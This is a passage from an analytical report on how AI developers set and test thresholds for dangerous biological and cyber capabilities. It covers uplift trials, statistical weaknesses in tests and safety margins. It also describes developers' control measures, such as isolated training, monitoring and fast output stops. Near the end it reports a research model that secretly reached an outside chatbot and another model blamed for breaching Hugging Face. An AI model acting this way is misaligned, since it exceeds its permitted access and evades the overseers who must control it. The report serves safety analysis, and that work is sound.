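Ho and Berg suggest the last meaning, which makes the two bars identical. The first has some support from Anthropic's previous round of tests. A comment on the post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* quotes that model's system card, where Anthropic named an average score of 80% in the group using the model as a sign of ASL-3 capabilities. If 0.8 still meant this, the trial could measure a score at the bar, and Opus 4 fell 17 points short. So one of the two bars was probably out of reach, but it is unlikely that the whole test was impossible to fail.

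Measuring uplift as a multiple of the control group's score is unreliable even when the threshold is achievable. If better search tools raised the control group's score to 40%, a perfect score would be an uplift of only 2.5 times, which is within the level that Anthropic called acceptable. Every model would then pass the trial, however dangerous it was. Small groups also make the multiple imprecise. Anthropic gave a range of 13 points either side of each group's average, and combining the extremes of those ranges gives an uplift of anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3 times.

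The fivefold figure makes more sense for the chance that a real project succeeds. If that chance is 1%, a model could multiply it by five and still leave it far below 100%. Anthropic described written plans as a much weaker proxy for real attempts, and said it had set a similar bar for them in order to be conservative. That would be conservative if large multiples were easier to achieve on paper than in a laboratory, but not once the multiple is above the test's maximum score, because no model could then reach the bar.

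The best defence of Anthropic is that the threshold didn't decide the outcome. Opus 4's 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the threshold to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. There was also evidence on the other side, because every participant's plan contained critical failures. A score of 63% therefore doesn't mean that a plan was nearly two-thirds of the way to working.

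### Treating one missing ability as proof of safety

Thresholds for the most serious biological risks usually describe an end state, such as being able to do everything a top specialist could contribute to a weapons project. An evaluator needs evidence about every part of the work to show that a model has crossed such a threshold, but can conclude that it hasn't if a single part is missing or uncertain. Since nobody can ethically test the whole project, some part will always be uncertain, so even honest evaluators will tend to conclude that the model hasn't crossed the threshold.

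Requiring a model to pass every test limits false alarms but can cause evaluators to miss real dangers. Suppose that a project has ten stages, with a test for each, and that each test gives the right answer 90% of the time. An evaluator declares the threshold crossed only if the model passes all ten. If the tests' errors are independent, a model that can do every stage will pass them all only 35% of the time, so the evaluator will miss the danger in about two cases out of three. A model that can do only nine of the stages will trigger a false alarm about 4% of the time.

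In June 2026, Anthropic had to make such a judgement about Claude Mythos 5, which it gave to vetted users and released to the public, with more safeguards, as Claude Fable 5. As with earlier models, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. It was harder to judge whether the model could replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to make a novel weapon. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models" and placed the model near the border.

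The strongest evidence for crossing the threshold came from an exercise on protecting a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists with PhDs, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models. After 16 hours, two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist had outperformed all three teams with one on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

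Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. With only six teams, the ranking is weak evidence for that. If specialist knowledge made no difference, teams without it would take the top two places one time in five by luck. All six teams also had the model, so the ranking can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The time saved is more striking, but the graders estimated it rather than measuring it.

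Other results supported the same conclusion. Several experts who tested the model said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. Chemists rated its help at or near specialist level in a few areas, but they also found arithmetic errors, so someone had to check its calculations by hand.

The threshold judgement rested on two weaknesses in the model. It was good at recombining published knowledge but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It also had poor strategic judgement, sometimes carrying out a plan after noticing a flaw in it, and it missed how errors build up over a long project. In a separate trial, five teams of three used the model to construct catastrophic scenarios, and all of their plans had critical gaps when examined. Anthropic added that it could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

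This is another case of giving more weight to the abilities a model lacks than to those it has. The threshold describes people with skills of their own, and a well-funded team of scientists could reject the model's bad plans and pick out its few good ideas, as the participants in Anthropic's tests had to do. Anthropic expected the model to speed up such teams and "materially increase their chances of success", and thought it might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

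But Anthropic's argument is stronger than the claim that one stage is unfinished. New ideas and sound judgement matter at every stage of original research, and they may be why a team hires a top specialist. If so, a model that lacks them would not meet the threshold as written, even if it made the team much faster. Anthropic also had reason to discount good test results, since in its experience models do worse on real work than on well-defined tasks, and people need considerable expertise to get the most out of them.

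Although Anthropic judged that the threshold had not been crossed, it still put new filters on advanced biology in Fable 5, planned a separate route for vetted researchers, and described the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low but higher than for any earlier model. Because of that verdict, the protections were at the company's discretion rather than required by a rule that applied once the evidence reached a stated level. A developer with the same evidence and less caution could have left them out.

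Anthropic reached the same verdict, "with some uncertainty", on the follow-up model, Mythos 5.1, and kept the same biological safeguards. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed that the model had probably not crossed the threshold. But it objected that the judgement depended on subjective grading by possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons, and that no outside group had checked it. It also said that one automated test may have understated the model's ability, because human participants had received an estimated two to ten times more resources. The reviewers saw only the public evidence, so their agreement gives the verdict some support but can't correct a mistake in the underlying tests.

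### Making the tests harder after every pass

A model that fails an easy test is probably safe. When a model passes, evaluators can reasonably object that the test was too easy and write a harder one. If they do this every time, no result will ever count as evidence of danger.

An easy test can rule out a dangerous capability, but passing it is weak evidence that a model has one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model could guide a novice through a dangerous project. Every model with that ability would pass a certain quiz, but so would 90% of models without it. Failing the quiz would reduce the chance to zero, while passing would raise it only to 11%. If every capable model would also pass a harder quiz, but only 20% of incapable ones would, passing that quiz would raise the chance to 36%. Harder tests therefore provide better evidence of danger, though this is useful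 only if somebody acts on the result.

This has already happened several times with biology tests. Ho and Berg found that models were mostly below expert level on public biology benchmarks in early 2023, but had clearly overtaken experts on most of them by mid-2025. Evaluators responded by moving from textbook questions to practical problems, then to long tasks and trials with people. Each time, they could point to something the previous test had left out.

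Anthropic's evaluation of Opus 4 shows that a passing score can leave open whether a model needs stronger safeguards. For two long virology tasks, Anthropic had decided that a score below 50% would rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards and a score above 80% would be evidence for it. Opus 4's best of five attempts at one task scored 83%, and on the other task it scored 72%, between the two cutoffs. Anthropic reported that the results increased its concern, but didn't conclude that the model had crossed the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards. By the time of Mythos 5, Anthropic described a score above 80% on these tasks only as "notable".

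Other tests of the same model gave conflicting results. One required a model to match or beat experts on at least 27 of 33 questions about biological weapons. Opus 4 beat them on 17, one fewer than its predecessor, though Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. Another required human-level scores on all four parts of a laboratory benchmark, and Opus 4 reached that level on three. With so many tests, a developer that wants to wait can nearly always find one that the model hasn't passed.

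The word "saturated" can also hide the change from one test to the next. Anthropic called the Virology Capabilities Test saturated because even its previous model had beaten the human experts. Ho and Berg disagreed because the best model at the time still scored far below the maximum. Evaluators who confuse beating the experts with reaching the maximum score may discard a useful test just as its results become worrying.

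Evaluators can raise the difficulty for reasons other than avoiding an unwelcome answer. Easy tests take few resources, and there is no point in running an eight-week laboratory trial on a model that can't answer basic questions. Evaluators also learn what a test misses only after a model has passed it. But harder tests take time. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but found that more powerful models are available before such studies finish. Someone can then always argue that the result no longer applies because it describes an older model.

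### Reading a full quiz score as the ability to make a weapon

High scores do not prove that a model is dangerous, but someone who notices all these ways to underestimate a model may overcorrect and assume they do. Transformer reports that leading models were already getting nearly perfect scores on common biology quizzes in 2023. If such scores meant that a model could guide a novice to a weapon, the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial should have done far better with AI than without it, but they did not.

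A quiz can be difficult but irrelevant to an attacker. In one part of the laboratory benchmark that Anthropic used, question writers put artificial errors into published procedures and asked models to find them. Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could look up the correct version. A perfect score would therefore show that a model understands the procedure without showing that it removes an obstacle for the attacker. For this reason, Anthropic argued that developers need uplift trials as well as quizzes.

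Even specialists may have put too much weight on a written test. In the survey whose respondents expected slow progress, the median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising fivefold to 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. In a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the novice laboratory trial with only a doubling of the risk, although that result would be much more direct evidence of danger. The comparison is only suggestive, because the surveys differ in their participants and timing, and the later baseline may already have included some risk from AI.

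Sceptics argue that knowledge was never the main barrier to biological attacks. According to Transformer, the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedical science every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the magazine that having the skills to use a biological weapon doesn't necessarily make someone want to. An attacker also needs a suitable laboratory, which is expensive to set up and hard to acquire without attracting attention.

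Technical success doesn't guarantee a catastrophe. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a chemical weapon and killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but mistakes in carrying out the attack kept the toll far lower than it might have been. A developer that tests only laboratory knowledge would overestimate the danger from a group like this, and could underestimate the danger from a model that is good at practical planning, which biology quizzes don't test.

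The sceptics give good reason to doubt that a high score makes an attack likely, and to doubt estimates that consider only technical skill. Their case is weaker as an argument that giving more people the skills would make little difference. Ten thousand new PhDs a year since 2001 adds up to about 250,000 people. If one in ten million skilled people attempted an attack each year, a group of that size would produce one attempt every 40 years on average, so 25 years without one would be unsurprising. If a model gave the same skills to 20 million people who were equally willing to attack, there would be two attempts a year on average.

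The historical record doesn't show which barrier matters most. Batalis told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to show whether lack of knowledge is what stops people. Ho and Berg add that many people already have access to suitable laboratories, and that virologists don't seem to consider hands-on skill much more important than other obstacles. They conclude that the 2025 tests neither provided strong evidence that models could help amateurs make weapons nor ruled it out.

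### Acting without a verdict

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards but applied them anyway, according to its *Activating ASL-3 protections* (2025). The safeguards included filters that blocked a narrow class of dangerous exchanges and more than 100 security controls, mainly to prevent criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the model. Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

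The rules at the time made this decision easier. Anthropic's policy allowed it to keep the weaker safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The company had to show that the model was safe enough without stronger safeguards, so an uncertain result counted in favour of adding them. In the judgement on Mythos 5, the burden of proof was reversed, and uncertainty about part of the work helped support the conclusion that the model had not crossed the threshold.

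Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified. The planning trial, the virology tasks and the experts who questioned the model all gave some cause for concern, but none settled the question. The experts found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. With evidence like this, a developer that waited for proof might have waited through several more generations of models.

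In February 2026, Anthropic called this situation a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. It had expected its thresholds to be much clearer, and had hoped that crossing one would help persuade governments and other developers to act. It found that the uncertainty was enough to justify its own precautions but made "a weak external case" for asking others to take them.

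### What each mistake costs

The survey gives a rough idea of how much harm a missed threshold could do. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the survey, defines the event as an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert's increase of 1.2 percentage points therefore means 1,200 more expected deaths for each year without adequate safeguards. Righetti's scenario, which assumes different abilities and a wider range of outcomes, adds about ten times as many. According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the survey, participants thought that model safeguards and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together bring the risk back close to the baseline.

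These figures are expert guesses about hypothetical conditions. A world in which models match top virologists would also differ from today's in other ways, so that ability would not account for all of the added risk. Developers also control only some of the protections. The estimates can show why missing a threshold would be serious, but they are too uncertain to determine how much safeguarding is needed.

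Unnecessary safeguards also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because dangerous work can look like ordinary research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of blocked questions as "sometimes comically" broad. In Anthropic's own apps, blocked questions went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so those users got weaker help rather than none. Even so, delaying a vaccine or treatment can also cause deaths, and nobody has a good estimate of how many.

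To weigh the two errors, let p be the chance that a model has crossed the threshold, L the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it has, and c the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards are worth having if p × L is greater than c, which means p must be greater than c/L. The chance has to be above 5% if the harm is 20 times the cost, and above 50% if the harm is only twice the cost.

The evidence needed therefore depends on the safeguard. A narrow filter is a small burden, and the developer can loosen it later, so a small chance of serious danger can justify one. This supports Anthropic's decision on Opus 4. Blocking nearly all of biology is a much larger burden and needs either a higher chance of danger or a larger potential harm to justify it, which is one reason to make such filters more precise. Publishing a model's weights is different because the developer can't take them back if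 it later finds the model had already crossed the threshold.

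## Setting thresholds when the shape of progress is uncertain

Developers have to set thresholds without knowing whether a dangerous ability will arrive gradually or suddenly. A design that works well under steady progress can fail if ability jumps, but guarding against every possible jump would restrict useful models for years. The table compares five designs, which developers can combine.

| Design | If progress is steady | If ability jumps |
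|---|---|---|
| Safety margin with an early-warning test | Gives a predictable amount of time to prepare | Works only if the margin is wider than the jump |
| Tests at fixed steps of time or computing power | Each round finds a small, expected gain | The whole jump can fall between two rounds |
| Warning levels for single bottlenecks | Show which obstacle is weakening, and how fast | Reveal a jump in a tested skill but not in an untested one |
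| Composite line built from several benchmarks | Gives a stable trend that is easy to extend | Can hide a jump in one skill |
| Threshold stated as expected harm | Connects ability with access and consequences | Doesn't detect the jump, but helps to show how much it matters |

### How wide a safety margin should be

A safety margin has to cover all the progress models can make between crossing the warning level and the day safeguards start working. If a developer tests every three months and needs three more months to build the safeguards, the margin has to cover up to six months of progress.

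To express this as a test score, suppose latent capability keeps rising by 0.55 units a year, the trend Ho and colleagues found on general benchmarks, and the test's success curve has a slope of 5. The slope is illustrative and wasn't measured on any hazardous-knowledge test. A year's progress then adds 0.55 × 5 = 2.75 logits. If today's model scores 10%, its successors will score about 18% in three months, 30% in six months and 63% in a year.

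Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it reaches 50% on this test. The table shows how low the trigger for safeguards has to be.

| What the margin covers | Width in capability units | Score that triggers safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Three months between tests | 0.14 | 33% |
| The same, plus three months to build safeguards | 0.28 | 20% |
| The same, plus a one-off jump worth half a year's progress | 0.55 | 6% |

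Allowing for the jump doubles the margin and lowers the trigger from 20% to 6%. A trigger this close to the floor is hard to use. On a 100-question test, a model whose true success rate is 6% would get five or fewer right about 44% of the time, and the developer would miss the warning. An easier test of the same skills would work better as an early warning. If that test is 0.55 units easier, a model at the trigger will score 50%, where the curve is steep and small differences in ability are easy to see.

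If no jump happens, the wider margin means that safeguards start about half a year earlier than necessary. If a jump does happen, it prevents a dangerous model from going without safeguards for up to half a year. If the safeguards prevent 20 times as much harm as they cost, the earlier rule for weighing the two errors justifies the wider margin when the chance of a jump is above 5%.

No margin is large enough to cover every possible jump. Assuming the same slope, GPT-6 Astra's rise from one success to ten on OpenAI's 22 intrusion targets would amount to about a year's progress in eight weeks. Allowing for an extra year's progress would require lowering the trigger in the example to below 2%.

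The calculation also depends heavily on the slope. With a slope of 2, a margin of six months would put the trigger at 37% instead of 20%. If a developer assumed a slope of 2 and the true slope was 5, a trigger at 37% would give only about ten weeks of warning. The developer can reduce this risk by first running the test on older models to see how quickly their scores rise with general capability.

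### Testing by the calendar or by computing power

Anterola and colleagues note that nine of the twelve safety policies METR reviewed specify how often the developer will run evaluations. A fixed schedule is simple and easy for outsiders to check. But if progress speeds up, a safety margin that was wide enough last year may be too narrow.

Testing each time training computing power grows by a fixed multiple partly solves this problem. Suppose a developer increases its training computing power fourfold each year and tests after every fourfold increase. If growth speeds up to sixteenfold a year, the tests will come every six months without any change to the rule. If ability rises with the logarithm of computing power, it will still rise by the same amount between tests.

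Scheduling tests by computing power alone would miss gains from other sources, such as new training data or a better harness, so it makes sense to test after a set increase in computing power or a set number of months, whichever comes first. Developers can run cheap automated tests much more often and save expensive trials with people for models that do well on the automated tests.

Neither schedule protects against a jump between two tests. Testing saved copies of a model during training would shorten the gap. It would also cover models that are still in development. An unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible for OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. A test just before public release would have come too late to prevent the breach.

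### How often tests notice a crossing

Frequent testing helps only if the tests can detect the dangerous ability. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) calculated how often a set of imperfect tests would detect that AI systems had crossed a threshold.

They put danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. Tests cover each part of the scale and detect danger there at a rate k, and the evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. If k is constant and AI systems are now x levels past the threshold, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is

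exp(−kx)

In the first example, danger rises by one level per time step, and one set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other. On average, the more sensitive set detects the threshold crossing half a step late, and the less sensitive set detects it one and a half steps late. The less sensitive set has k = 0.5, so at the top of the scale, five levels past the threshold, the chance that it has missed the crossing is exp(−2.5), or about 8%.

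Evaluators are much more likely to miss a crossing if they neglect the upper end of the scale. When Bova and colleagues reduced k to 0.1 above level 6, the weaker set's chance of missing the crossing rose to exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 41%. When they also moved the threshold up into the poorly tested range, the chance rose above 80%. Developers could easily neglect this range, because they have little reason to write tests that every current model would fail.

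Concentrating tests on the upper end doesn't work well either, because evaluators then notice that the threshold has been crossed about one step later than with even coverage, and learn little beforehand about how fast danger is rising. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the level of current systems and tests well above it.

By the same formula, if AI systems went from level 4 to level 8 in one release, the tests would miss the crossing 22% of the time with k = 0.5 throughout, and about half the time with the neglected upper end. Harder tests therefore provide some protection against a jump. But even when they work, the evaluator learns about the crossing when the system is already three levels past the line, so the safeguards have to be ready before then.

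These probabilities come from invented detection rates, and Bova and colleagues say that the rates of real tests are hard to estimate. They also assume that danger varies along a single dimension and that tests never give false alarms. They warn that, in practice, evaluators working to a deadline may dismiss the first real warning as a false alarm. So even a sensitive test is of limited use unless the developer has decided in advance how to respond to a positive result.

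### Warning levels for single bottlenecks

If a threshold describes a complete weapons project, a developer can cite one missing ability as a reason not to act. Setting a separate warning level for each major obstacle avoids this problem, because progress on one is enough to require a response. These levels can also be based on results that are safe to collect, such as how long novices take to finish a stage with a model's help, or how often an expert has to correct the model.

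In the earlier example of a ten-stage project, nine stages were nearly certain to succeed and the tenth was the bottleneck. If the success rate at the tenth stage rises by 0.25 logits a month, a developer warned at 20% has about five and a half months before the rate reaches 50%.

If ability at the bottleneck jumps, the developer will see it at the next test, whereas an average might hide it. But this works only if the developer has identified the right bottleneck. Anterola and colleagues point out that people can complete some stages by several routes, and that a calculation based on one route will underestimate their chances. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 27%. A warning level based on one route could therefore go unreached even as the stage as a whole became much easier.

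Shanghai AI Lab uses a related system in which red lines mark outcomes it considers unacceptable and yellow lines mark specific threat scenarios that could lead to them. If a model is below the yellow line, the developer can release it normally and keep monitoring it. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is above the red line, the developer should suspend its development or release.

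In July 2025, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the 18 models it tested were already past the yellow line for biology and chemistry. It said it would need detailed threat modelling to say more. The line therefore gave little advance notice in biology, since it didn't distinguish most models from one another or show how far they were from the red line. A warning level is most useful if the developer sets it before models reach it and specifies a response.

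*Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee et al., 2026), a RAND report, sets out an "if-then" scheme for specialised biological tools. If a tool reaches a specified hazardous capability, policymakers take a specified action. Some of these actions prepare for capabilities that don't exist yet. The report argues that no mechanism currently ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools, and that existing rules can't respond in near real time.

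Agreeing on responses in advance saves the most time when capability jumps, because governments usually need longer than a few months to negotiate new rules. It also covers specialized tools, a gap in developers' own policies, which mostly concern general-purpose models. But someone still has to notice when a tool reaches the stated capability, and the universities and small companies that make specialized tools may not have a testing team.

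### Lines built from several benchmarks

A developer can also combine many tests into one score and set a threshold on it. The combined score is more precise than any one test. If each of ten tests measures ability with a standard error of 0.3 logits, and the errors are independent, the standard error of their average is about 0.1. If the score is based on the success curve, the developer can also replace a test that models have mastered with a harder one and keep the same scale. This makes it harder to postpone a decision by switching tests.

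However, an average can hide a jump in a single skill. If one of the ten skills suddenly improves by 2 logits and the other nine don't change, the average rises by only 0.2, even if that skill was the one holding attackers back. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have recently risen by about 0.5 logits a year, so a gain of 0.2 would look like about five months of ordinary progress.

The developer could instead act whenever any one of the ten tests crosses its threshold. But if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40%. Requiring three tests to cross would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 1%, but the developer would then not act on a jump in only one or two skills. A reasonable compromise is to use the composite score to track general progress and set separate thresholds for the few skills that experts consider bottlenecks.

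Anterola and colleagues propose another kind of threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, based on the pace of progress. Models would cross it by improving at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. On Ho and colleagues' scale, that means gaining about 0.69 units in three months instead of 0.14. This threshold measures acceleration directly, but it needs three months of data, so it can only confirm a change that has already happened.

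### Thresholds stated as expected harm

The designs above measure what models can do, but governments and the public mainly care about how much harm will follow. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola et al., July 2026) tries to express companies' different thresholds in terms of harm. For each type of attack, it starts with the product described earlier, N × P × h (attempts per year, chance of success and harm per success), and subtracts the harm that would happen without AI. It then adds up the results and multiplies the total by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own service, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the weights.

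A threshold based on risk takes account of who has access to a model as well as what the model can do. The same model could be acceptable inside a company and unacceptable on the open internet, but a threshold based only on ability would treat both cases the same. A risk threshold also helps after a jump in ability, because the developer can work out how much it would have to restrict access to bring the risk back down.

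The cyber example shows why such numbers are appealing but also dangerous. Starting from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of damage a year, Anterola and colleagues calculate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion. To limit the added damage to $1 billion, the developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the public level.

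The inputs to that percentage are imprecise. The 90% interval for cybercrime damage runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and Anterola and colleagues chose the factors for different kinds of release themselves. They also left out AI's benefits to defenders. About 73% of the extra harm comes from common, low-value crimes such as phishing. The $1 billion benchmark comes from California's SB 53, where it refers to a single incident, while their total covers a year of mostly small ones.

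The only strong claim is about public access, where the extra harm exceeds $1 billion even at the low end of the range. This is a useful result about total damage, but it doesn't show that a single catastrophe is likely.

Anterola and colleagues propose that stronger safeguards begin when a model's rate of completing the whole attack on AISI's simulated corporate network is distinguishable from zero. This trigger doesn't rely on the dollar figures. Evaluators would fix the harness, the number of attempts and a budget of 100 million tokens in advance.

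The proposed statistical rule does not stop the decision from depending on one lucky run, as it is meant to. It requires the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, which happens whenever a model succeeds even once. The chance of reaching the trigger therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% would reach it 40% of the time in ten attempts and 92% of the time in 50.

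The trigger would also have given no early warning in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, completed none of its ten attempts, while Mythos Preview, released in April, completed six of ten in AISI's more recent evaluation. The average number of steps completed would have given better warning. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed two of ten attempts that April, so a common trigger would still have had the benefit of requiring stronger safeguards at both OpenAI and Anthropic, even though Anthropic had no cyber threshold of its own.

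### Why biology has no numerical threshold yet

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method for biology and concluded that there was too little evidence to set a number. In cyber operations, researchers can count attacks, study breaches and watch models attack a practice network. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can estimate N from a record of attempts. Nobody has observed P for a complete project, and h is a guess about events that haven't happened. Experts can estimate these values, but no one can check the estimates against outcomes.

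A trigger also needs a test that models haven't yet mastered, that outside groups have validated, and that covers the whole project. Anterola and colleagues found no biology test with all three properties. The Virology Capabilities Test has the first two but covers only part of the work. Anthropic's uplift trials come closer to covering the whole project, but other groups can't repeat them.

Results from those trials show that a precise threshold would mean little at present. The uplift in raw protocol scores was 1.82 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times with Opus 4.5, just short of a preset signal of 2. Opus 4.6 appeared slightly less helpful. Anthropic tested few people and published no confidence intervals for these figures, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 could easily be chance.

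Anterola and colleagues describe what a threshold could look like but don't set one. Experts would estimate how much a model improves the chance of success at each stage of an attack, giving a range to show their uncertainty, and a computer would combine these estimates in many simulations. The threshold might be crossed if the overall chance of success doubled in at least a tenth of the simulations. The improvement would have to come from the stages that now limit attackers, not from those that mainly require information, where models already do very well.

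The simulation would show experts' uncertainty but couldn't remove it. Righetti's estimates of the yearly chance of an epidemic, for example, ranged from 0.15% to 12.75% in the scenario with AI help. A threshold of 1% a year falls inside that range, so the same evidence could put the risk above or below the threshold. The result would depend on which percentile is compared with the threshold, and choosing that percentile means deciding how much risk to accept.

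An expected-harm threshold could also be too lenient for the law. SB 53 applies to much smaller harms than the companies' biological thresholds do, so a developer could stay below a threshold set for mass casualties and still face a risk that the law counts as catastrophic.

### What developers do now

Developers increasingly add safeguards before they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. For example, OpenAI began monitoring every use of Astra with tools on August 7, 2026, more than three weeks before OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the model's Critical rating for cybersecurity.

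Constantin reports that OpenAI also made the monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the threshold is an existing model, OpenAI only has to judge whether a new model is at least as capable as one it already knows, not how close the new model is to causing a catastrophe. The drawback is that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed.

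Requiring a safety case raises the burden of proof further. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

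Stelling and colleagues distinguish three arguments a developer can make in a safety case: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. The argument from inability is the most vulnerable to a jump in capability, because one release can make it false. For misuse, an argument based on safeguards can still hold after a jump, provided the developer has tested the safeguards against attackers using stronger models than the current one.

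That November, OpenAI set out a staged system in *Managing frontier AI risk* that separates research, employee use and public release. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a review before the model moves to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI may halt training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

The safeguards differ between stages:

- During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without internet access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.
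- When employees start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's own code. OpenAI tests its behaviour first and adds classifiers against cyber and biological misuse.
- Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, and outside groups examine the most capable models. Afterwards, it also investigates suspicious accounts.

This arrangement works well when progress is uncertain because the strictest isolation comes first, when the developer knows least about the model. Having safeguards ready also reduces the margin a developer needs. In the earlier example, the developer would no longer need three months to build them, so the trigger would rise from 6% to 11%, even with an allowance for the jump.

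A threshold system depends on responding quickly as well as early. On September 20, 2026, a research model found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Monitoring caught this behaviour although nobody had predicted it, which is a good reason not to rely on forecasts alone.

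### The cost to legitimate research

Every threshold design that guards against jumps will sometimes restrict a harmless model. If a wide margin also triggers broad filters like those on Claude Fable 5, researchers may lose useful help for months as a precaution against a jump that never happens.

Developers can reduce this loss by limiting who gets access instead of blocking a subject for everyone. OpenAI offers stronger capabilities to vetted users through two programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences. Vetting reduces expected harm while keeping most of the benefit. It works less well for students, small laboratories and researchers in countries where the developer can't easily check credentials, and a determined attacker might pass the checks.

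A developer can also strengthen its response as the evidence grows. It might monitor more closely at the first warning, add narrow filters at the second and restrict access only near the dangerous level. If progress is steady, this keeps the burden low most of the time. But if ability jumps past several levels at once, the developer will need the strictest response immediately, so it has to build and test that response in advance.

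### Discretion that outsiders can't check

Even a carefully designed threshold has little effect if the developer can reinterpret it after seeing the results. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve published policies overall scores between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%. Many of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. The low scores partly reflect how new the field is, but a developer could score 54% by combining the best existing practices from every company.

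Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. All three are part of the same organisation. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The decision shows that internal standards can delay a product, but outsiders would need to know exactly where the bar was and how the model performed to judge whether the decision was right.

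Developers need some discretion because rules written in advance can't anticipate every result. Anthropic used its discretion to add safeguards to Claude Fable 5 that its threshold assessment didn't require. But discretion is most dangerous when capability jumps, because the company must then make an expensive decision quickly, possibly while facing a competing release. Several developers also measure risk relative to their competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards fall across the industry.

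A developer can limit its discretion by publishing the test, the budget, the number of attempts and its planned response before it sees any results. Outside evaluators could then repeat the test. Safeguards are harder to check. Anterola and colleagues say auditors would need to know how often people get past identity checks and monitoring, and how well the company protects the model's weights. No public body can currently compel companies to meet a shared threshold and provide that information.

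SB 53 may even encourage developers to keep their commitments vague. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but it doesn't penalise developers for missing standards their frameworks never included. A developer that commits to a precise trigger therefore takes on a legal risk that a developer with a vaguer one can avoid.
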